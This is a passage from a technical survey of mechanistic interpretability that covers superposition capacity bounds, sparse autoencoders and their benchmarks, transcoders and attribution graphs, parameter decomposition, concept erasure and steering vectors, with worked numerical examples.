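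*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calculates how many dimensions linear reading requires. Here m is the number of features, d the number of dimensions, k the largest number of features active at once, and ε the largest error we allow in any readout. Feature strengths lie between −1 and 1 in the linear case. O(…) means some constant times the expression is enough, and Ω(…) means at least some constant times it is necessary.

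| Decoder | Dimensions d |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear (compressed sensing) | O(k log(m/k)) are enough |
| One matrix | O(k² log m) are enough, and Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) are necessary |

The constants for one matrix depend on ε, and the lower bound requires ε to be greater than √5·k^(3/2)/√m.

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Its standard decoder finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activation. The decoder solves a new optimisation problem for each activation, so when it reads one feature it can account for which others are likely to be active. A matrix uses the same weights for every activation, so each of its readouts must tolerate interference from any k features.

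The nearly perpendicular directions from earlier are enough to prove the upper bound. If every cosine is below ε/k, then k active features interfere by less than ε in total. The number of dimensions needed to keep every cosine below μ grows as (log m)/μ², and setting μ = ε/k gives k²(log m)/ε². The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout directions may differ from the feature directions. The proof shows that with too few dimensions, at least one readout responds noticeably to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together causes an error larger than ε.

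With a million features and ten active at once, k log(m/k) is about 115 and k² log m is about 1,380. With twenty active, they are about 216 and 5,530, so the first roughly doubles and the second quadruples. Both expressions leave out constants, so they don't give actual dimension counts. With ten active, the random construction needs cosines below 0.05 to keep the error below 0.5, which is small enough to tell whether a feature is active. This takes about 22,000 dimensions.

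That is more dimensions than many language models have, but far fewer than a million. The number of dimensions needed also grows slowly with the number of features. A trillion features would need only 44,000 dimensions. So for fixed k, the number of features that one matrix can read is still exponential in the number of dimensions. The guarantee also covers every combination of up to k features, whereas the toy models allow errors on rare combinations.

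Feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. The paper gives an example in which they are all highly correlated, but each readout is nearly perpendicular to every other feature's direction. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths near one and the errors are small, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular.

### Neurons that respond to several things

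A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Superposition can produce such neurons, but so can rotating the feature directions. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each has its own neuron. Rotating both by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but there are still only two features, and they are perpendicular.

Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random initial weights happened to tie several features most strongly to the same neuron, and training sometimes preserved this arrangement. Human judgements of what a neuron means are also not very reliable. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, the inputs that most strongly activated random directions looked coherent about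 as often as those that most strongly activated actual neurons.

### Computing new features with shared neurons

The toy models so far only store and recover features, but a real layer also computes new ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can compute only 20 if each neuron is used for a single feature. The trained network used each neuron for a single feature when the features were dense, but used every neuron for many features when each feature was active on only 0.1% of inputs.

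In one of these networks, features share neurons in a way that limits interference. For example, a neuron might read two features with weights 2 and −0.5 and write to their outputs with weights 0.5 and 2. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5, so it correctly adds 1 to the second output and adds only 0.25 to the first. If the first feature is 1, the activation is 2, so the neuron correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. Another neuron then lowers the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

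Computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least a constant times √(m log m) neurons. Storing them can take as few as a constant times log m. For a million features, √(m log m) is about 3,700 and log m is about 14.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, seem to contradict this bound. They construct a layer that computes, for every pair of m features, whether both are active, to within a small error. There are about m²/2 pairs, but the layer needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the simplest version, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging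 the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives the answer for that pair.

Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family, depending on its weights. Such an architecture needs enough parameters to specify which function it computes, while a single fixed function, such as the list of all pairs, can need far fewer. The logarithmic factors also matter at realistic sizes. They come to about 25 billion for one version of the construction with a million features, so we can infer little about practical networks from the formula.

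It is less clear when training finds such solutions. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, 50 neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features better than they could without sharing neurons between features. Later researchers found that the task had accidentally included a linear mixture of the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then replaced the squared-error loss with a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The network learned all 100 features about equally well, whereas with squared errors it had learned half of them perfectly and ignored the rest.

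A probe is not enough to detect this kind of computation. Hänni and colleagues also show that a linear readout of the outputs of suitable random layers can detect whether both features of a pair are active, even though those layers were not trained to compute this.

### Evidence from larger models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers can't check directly whether they outnumber the dimensions. The unembedding is an exception if we treat each token as a feature. Tokens far outnumber dimensions, so their rows in the unembedding matrix can't all be orthogonal.

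*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses this case to explain why wider models have lower loss. The squared cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so if interference causes most of the loss, doubling the width should halve the loss. The paper reports that the loss of open language models fell roughly as 1/d^0.91, close to this prediction. It cautions that the analysis measured overlaps only in the unembedding and that a matching exponent does not identify the cause.

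For other layers, the evidence is less direct. Elhage and colleagues note that real networks, like their toy models, often have both polysemantic and single-feature neurons in the same layer. In the image model InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, perhaps because they detect rarer things. This fits the role of sparsity in the toy models, but rotation and chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

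Elhage and colleagues make a more specific prediction about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token. They expect less superposition in these models because extra neurons add little computation when they are rarely used. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

Superposition may also help explain adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Small changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large change in one readout. In the toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In small classifiers that Shi and colleagues describe, attacks stopped working once the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. Results from larger networks are mixed. In models trained to resist attacks, one study found signs of less superposition, while another found that the effective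 number of features could rise.

The basic theory treats features as independent, but real features often occur together. In the toy models, features that always occurred together had perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room they lay side by side, and with still less they merged into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

Overlap between correlated features can even help. Suppose two features always have the same strength and their directions have a cosine of 0.5. When both have strength 1, each readout gives 1.5, and multiplying by 2/3 gives the correct value. Here the overlap carries information about the feature, although it counts as error in the capacity bounds. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated features help reconstruct one another and form clusters and circles,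 similar to some structures in language models. Random interference between independent features would not produce these patterns.

The number of features in a model also depends on what we count as a feature. If three perpendicular directions represent an object's size, colour and shape, and each attribute has two possible values, then the eight combinations, such as "large red square", each have their own direction in the same three dimensions. This is superposition only if we count the combinations, rather than the three attributes, as features.

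Overlap also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. In the triangle, a neuron that reads the first feature has a weight of −0.5 for each of the other two, even if these connections do nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central problem in explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one input. If correlated features also overlap for useful reasons, researchers can't dismiss every unexpected weight as interference.

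## Sparse dictionaries and the circuits built from them

If a model stores its features along overlapping directions, someone who has only the activations must identify both the directions and which of them make up any given activation. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning. Two 2023 papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), approached it with a small network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE.

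### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the feature directions, and there are usually many more of them than x has entries. Training minimises the average of

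‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over a large set of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, makes every bit of feature strength costly, so most strengths end up at zero. Each column of W_d has length one, because otherwise the SAE could evade the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

Suppose the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are the three directions of the triangle in the previous section, and all the constants are zero. The encoder then gives the same readouts as before. For the activation (0.5, 0.87), which is the sum of the first two directions, these are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after ReLU. The decoder returns 0.5·(1, 0) + 0.5·(−0.5, 0.87) = (0.25, 0.43), so the SAE identifies the right two features but recovers only half of the activation. It reconstructs (1, 0), where only the first feature is active, without error.

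A better encoder can't fix every case. The first feature should have strength 1 at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). These points don't lie on one line, so the only affine function equal to 1 at all three is the constant 1, which would also give the feature strength 1 when it is absent. A method that searched for the best strengths for each activation separately would find the correct ones, 1 and 1. Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker encoder because it can train on billions of activations, and because a stronger method might recover features that the model can't access. An SAE has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

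Only the ReLU is nonlinear. Once we know which features are active, the reconstruction is an affine function of the activation.

The sparsity penalty helps determine the dictionary, because reconstruction alone doesn't. Yao and colleagues point out that one can mix the directions with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the strengths. For example, the vector (1, 0) has strengths 1 and 0 in the usual basis and 0.71 and 0.71 in a basis rotated by 45°. Both bases reconstruct it perfectly, but the L1 penalty is 1 in the usual basis and 1.41 in the rotated one. The penalty leaves little freedom beyond reordering the features and flipping their signs. The reconstruction error also assumes that the ordinary dot product is the right way to measure distance. Doubling one coordinate of every activation would make errors there count four times as much.

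The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate feature strengths. If only one feature is active, its true strength is 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss (2 − f)² + 0.4f is lowest at f = 1.8. Newer designs control sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths for each activation, BatchTopK SAEs do the same across a whole batch, and JumpReLU SAEs set strengths below a learned threshold to zero.

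### The first dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of the layer's activations, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable and more specific than the neurons.

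They had first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic because responding to several features can give a lower loss than responding to one, even without a shortage of dimensions. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron for four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model is certain in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

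Researchers soon applied SAEs to larger models. In a well-known 2024 result described by Lee and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that increasing it steered the model's text towards the bridge. They also reported features for security vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy and deception. A few vivid features can't establish that the other entries in a dictionary are equally good. Bricken and colleagues had already looked for a simple numerical measure of whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory.

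### Errors, splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) never reconstruct activations perfectly, but their errors are partly predictable. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear map of the original activation predicts a large fraction of the error vector, and that a linear readout accurately predicts the error's length. Small and large SAEs also tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. A bigger dictionary may therefore not be enough to remove the error. Some of what the model represents may have a denser structure than a sum of a few features.

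The features an SAE learns can be at the wrong level of generality. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases a general feature would cover, and the general feature no longer activates on them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

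The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to absorb general features into specific ones. Suppose a model represents "US city" as (1, 0) and what is specific to New York as (0, 1), so that "New York" produces (1, 1). Using both features to reconstruct this activation gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single New York feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favors leaving the "US city" feature inactive on New York, even though the model represents New York as a US city. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, are one attempt to preserve both general and specific features.

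A dictionary can also depend on the random seed used to train it. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared SAEs trained from different seeds. When SAEs were trained with too little compute, the reconstruction error could appear to have converged even though the directions from two runs were barely more alike than those of two random dictionaries. This may not hold for well-trained SAEs, but it shows that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that another run would find the same features.

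### Comparisons with simple probes and random dictionaries

We don't have a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether SAEs help with a practical task, training probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained two kinds of probe on activations of Gemma 2 9B. One kind read the activation directly, and the other read only the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

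The experiment imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when the training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data, but they found no consistent gain in any of these conditions. SAE features helped them spot problems in the datasets, but simpler methods found similar problems.

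Probing is in one respect an unfavourable test of SAEs. Their main attraction is that they might reveal properties nobody thought to label, but someone who trains a probe already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples of it. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks. Researchers still disagree about steering. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a paper that claims in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, written in reply to a paper that claims the opposite in its title.

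Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200, where a match meant a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

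This is a severe test. With 3,200 features and 20 of them active, k log(m/k) from the previous section is about 100 and k² log m is about 3,200. These expressions omit constants, but 100 dimensions seem to be near the limit even for compressed sensing, and real residual streams have thousands. Still, the result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

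Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. One version kept its random feature directions, another kept its random encoder, and a third could change its feature directions only if their cosine similarity to the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above. On standard benchmarks, these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

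The third version is less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of length 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is enough for every feature to learn something specific. But the small differences are still a problem for anyone using the benchmarks as evidence that training found the model's features.

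In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the reconstruction and interpretability scores were similar to those from trained models, probably because a random network's activations still reflect structure in the input text. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that other interpretability researchers accept the result but think the automated system that writes and scores the explanations is partly responsible.

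The benchmarks are also noisy. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of its measures could get worse as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. One tests whether removing features can stop a probe from relying on a misleading correlation, such as a profession's link to gender. The other tests whether removing the features for one class damages that class's probe more than the probes for other classes.

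Chanin then trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. Apart from the reconstruction measures, the most reliable was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Chanin estimates that, for probing with a single feature on SAEBench's original five datasets, two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Many published improvements to SAEs may therefore be due to chance, and the benchmarks may be too insensitive to show what training adds to a random dictionary.

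### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not how the network computed it. Even with good dictionaries for an MLP layer's input and output, each output feature can depend nonlinearly on many input features through the layer's neurons. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder can then replace the layer, and its features read through one matrix and write through another.

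Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the feature strengths there and the predicted MLP output are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

where Eₗ is the encoder at layer l and Dₖₗ is the decoder from features at layer k to the MLP output at layer l. The loss again combines squared error with a sparsity penalty.

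Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features, with 235 active per token, left an error of 21.7%. With all its MLP layers replaced, the 18-layer model still gave the same top prediction on half of a set of test prompts. (These were prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the test left out the easy cases.)

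### Attribution graphs

A replacement that agrees with the original model half the time is too inaccurate to explain a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed vectors, called error nodes, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values. By construction, the resulting model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds.

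This makes it possible to draw a graph. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of the source and wₛₜ adds up all the linear paths from the directions the source writes to the direction the target reads. A feature's input, before its threshold, is the sum of the edges that lead into it.

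As an example of an edge in the toy model from the first section, suppose a feature at "black" has strength 2 and writes along (1, 0, 1), a feature in a later layer at "cat" reads along (0, 1, 1), and the recorded norms are 1. The attention head's OV circuit sends (1, 0, 1) to (3, 0, 3), and the attention weight from "cat" to "black" is 0.67, so (2, 0, 2) arrives at "cat" for each unit of the source. The dot product of (2, 0, 2) with (0, 1, 1) gives the weight w = 2. The edge is the source's strength times w, or 2 × 2 = 4. If the target also receives 0.5 from an embedding and −1 from an error node, its total input is 3.5, which is above a threshold of 1, so the target is active.

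This weight depends on the prompt because it includes an attention weight. If both features were at the same position, the direct path through the residual stream would have weight (1, 0, 1)·(0, 1, 1) = 1 for every prompt.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might first identify the state, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

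In the graph, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, and the word "capital" fed features that promote saying the name of a capital. The Texas and capital-name features together fed features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin". The researchers grouped and labelled the features by hand before they tested anything.

They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

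The changed answer, "Sacramento", is better evidence than the changes inside the graph. To intervene on a cross-layer feature, the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to some layer, so direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph whether or not the graph is right. The procedure doesn't guarantee the answer "Sacramento". That answer shows that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital, but not how much the direct path contributes to the normal answer.

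Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Such intermediate features are necessary because a feature's input is an affine function of the information about the two numbers. An affine function's values at 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values at 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a feature that is active for both sums equal to 5 would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same constraint stops a single matrix from computing exclusive-or.

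Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which path matters, but not exactly how suppressing its features would change the answer.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are successes. Error nodes are one cause of failure, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs themselves, so a trace stops when it reaches one. When a prompt asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

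Freezing attention is another limitation, because the circuit then doesn't show why a head attends where it does. To address this, Kamath and colleagues decomposed attention scores into sums over pairs of query and key features.

The graphs also omit inactive features, which can be just as important. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The explanation for why the model answered a question may therefore depend on a suppressed feature that the graph doesn't show. Feature splitting also makes the graphs harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, which is why they have to group features by hand.

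A transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs while computing them in a different way. On one prompt about capitals, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

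To measure such discrepancies, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the version used to build the graph. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and agreement got much worse over further layers. They also removed features from the original model, and the effect on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. The graphs are therefore useful for finding hypotheses, but each hypothesis still needs to be tested separately.

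We could learn more about the model from weights that hold for every prompt than from any single graph. But these weights are subject to the interference described in the previous section, and many of the largest connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by the average activation of the source feature when the target is active, which removes many meaningless connections. This also hides some real connections, because when one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are seldom active together.

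The method has nevertheless spread beyond the company that developed it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds the graphs for open-weight models. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, use ready-made transcoders with 16,384 features for each MLP layer of two small Gemma 3 models. These are skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output, so the sparse features only have to account for what that map doesn't capture.

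### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

SAEs and transcoders learn from activations, so they can pick up structure in the text that has little to do with the model's computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's weights into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

The matrix that stores the triangle's three features in two dimensions has columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It is the sum of three rank-1 pieces, each of which keeps one column and sets the other two to zero. When only the second feature is active, deleting the other two pieces leaves the output unchanged. A singular value decomposition would give only two pieces, for example one for each output coordinate, and the second feature would need both. Parameter decomposition can thus find more pieces than the rank of the matrix, just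 as an SAE can find more features than the activations have dimensions.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its objective requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input, and favors simple pieces, which in practice means low rank. A piece can span several layers. They tested the method on toy models where the correct answer was known, including one that stores features in superposition. It was computationally demanding, because each piece was as large as the whole set of weights, and its results were sensitive to the training settings.

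Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's stochastic parameter decomposition, from later the same year, splits each matrix into rank-1 pieces, which take far less memory. For each input, small auxiliary networks estimate how much each piece matters. Training then shrinks pieces with low estimates by random amounts and penalises any change in the output, since removing all or part of an unnecessary piece should have no effect. This criterion is more demanding than reconstructing an activation because it tests how the pieces affect what the model computes.

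The stochastic method needed less compute and was less sensitive to its settings, but the models in that paper were still small and artificial. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has since applied parameter decomposition to a language model, including its query and key matrices, which attribution graphs do not explain. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on models the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and for a language model there is again no list of true mechanisms to compare the pieces with.

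## Erasing, adding and swapping along directions and subspaces

Researchers use probes, dictionaries and attribution graphs to identify directions that a model may use. They then test these directions by editing activations along them while the model runs. Three common edits are erasing, adding and swapping. As an example, let the activation be h = (2, 1) and the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The reading of h along d is h · d = 2. For the swap, let s = (−1, 2) be the activation at the same place in a run on another prompt. Its reading along d is 1.

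| Edit | Formula | New activation | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase d | h − (h · d)d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Add 3d | h + 3d | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Swap along d | h + (s · d − h · d)d | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |

All three edits leave the part of h perpendicular to d, (0.8, −0.6), unchanged. Editing a subspace instead of a single direction uses the projection of h onto the subspace in place of its component along d.

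Erasing a component tests whether the model's output depends on it. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the component, or later layers may have compensated for its loss. If the output changes, the cause may be that zero is unusual for the component. For example, a component that normally lies between 9 and 11 never takes the value 0 on real text, so some researchers set it to its average instead.

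Adding tests whether more of the component is enough to change the output as expected. The researcher chooses how much to add, and a large addition can push the activation far outside its normal range. Yao and colleagues point out that adding a vector and erasing it depend on different properties of the vector. Doubling its length doubles the addition but doesn't change the erasure. An experiment in which both edits work therefore supports two claims, one about adding a vector of a certain length and one about the line that the vector spans.

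Swapping tests whether the component carries the information that differs between two runs. The model produced the new reading in the other run, though it may never produce that reading together with the rest of h.

Researchers can also combine edits to test whether two directions work independently. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studied two directions related to whether a model relies on the text it is given. Their cosine similarity was only 0.146 in a 1,536-dimensional stream, but a small cosine is weak evidence of independence. The paper therefore added one direction while continuously erasing the other. The added direction kept its effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, erasing the other direction had already raised the score from 0.467 to 0.504, which may have left little room for improvement.

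### Hiding a property from linear readers

Erasing a single probe's direction often leaves the property readable. Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) therefore trains a linear probe, projects the activations onto the subspace perpendicular to the probe's direction, and repeats both steps on the result until a new probe does no better than guessing.

This can remove much more than the property. In the earlier example with activations (a + c, c), suppose the property a is 1 and −1 equally often, and the unrelated variable c has mean 0 and variance 1. The readout for a has direction (1, −1), and projecting it out leaves (a + 2c)/2 times (1, 1). A second probe can still partly predict a from what is left, so the method projects out (1, 1) too. This leaves nothing, so the method has erased c as well as a.

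The first step fails because a moves the activation along (1, 0), which is not the direction of the readout. LEACE, a 2023 method by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, takes both directions into account. It relies on a theorem about properties with a fixed set of possible values. Under all the usual training losses, linear probes for such a property do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. LEACE therefore makes these averages equal, using the affine map that changes the activations least in mean squared terms.

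For a property with two values, let δ be the difference between the two average activations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. With w = Σ⁻¹δ, LEACE replaces h by

h − δ · (w · (h − μ)) / (w · δ)

In the example, δ is (2, 0) and w is (2, −2), so LEACE subtracts (a, 0) and leaves (c, c), which removes the property and keeps the unrelated variable's full contribution. This is an oblique projection because it reads along w and removes along δ. The orthogonal projection that erases (1, 0) would also hide a from every linear probe, but it would subtract (a + c, 0), a mean squared change of 2 instead of 1.

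The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. In the exclusive-or example, with all four inputs equally likely, the average activation is (0.5, 0.5) whether the property is 0 or 1. LEACE therefore leaves the activations unchanged, and the two-neuron MLP can still compute the property perfectly.

This matters for experiments on transformers because the MLPs in later layers may recover the property from what LEACE leaves behind, and attention may copy it from other token positions. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer in turn. Even then, an unchanged output would not rule out that the model uses the property. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution used to compute the averages, and other kinds of text may have different averages.

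### Steering with a difference of means

The simplest way to find a vector to add is to collect activations from two sets of texts that differ in one respect and subtract their averages:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation for one set and μ₋ the average for the other. Adding λv during a run, with some strength λ, is the most common form of steering. The vector estimates a displacement, so it avoids the problem with the readout in the example above, provided that the two sets don't also differ in other ways.

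Sentiment is one of the best-studied cases. Tigges and colleagues (2023) used short film reviews that differed in whether their adjectives and verbs were positive or negative, and had the model predict a word that summed up the film. According to Lee and colleagues, the models studied included GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction with several methods, including a difference of means, a linear probe, principal component analysis and a search for the direction along which swapping activations best changes the output. The resulting directions were similar, which is reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses. For example, a probe can pick up properties correlated with sentiment, while principal component analysis uses no labels and finds the direction of greatest variation, which may not be sentiment.

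They then tested the direction on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from real film reviews. Erasing it removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying sentiment. A model that was right 90% of the time on a two-way choice would fall to about 60%. Erasing the direction only at commas accounted for 36 of those 76 percentage points, although commas have no sentiment. The models apparently gather the sentiment of the preceding words at punctuation marks, where later positions can read it. Since 24% of the above-chance accuracy remained, this one direction captures most, but not all, of what these models use for the task.

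Chat models' refusal of harmful requests can also depend on a single direction.

A method that shows what a model uses may still be a poor way to control it. The AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these grades, so it was zero if any grade was zero, as when a vector made the model repeat the concept over and over.

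Prompting steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means vectors and SAE features did much worse. But difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present in a text, so a direction can separate two kinds of activation well and still steer poorly when added. Wu, Arora and colleagues also trained a single direction per concept for these tasks, and it steered considerably better than the difference of means. So when a difference of means steers poorly, another single direction may still work.

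### When steering vectors fail

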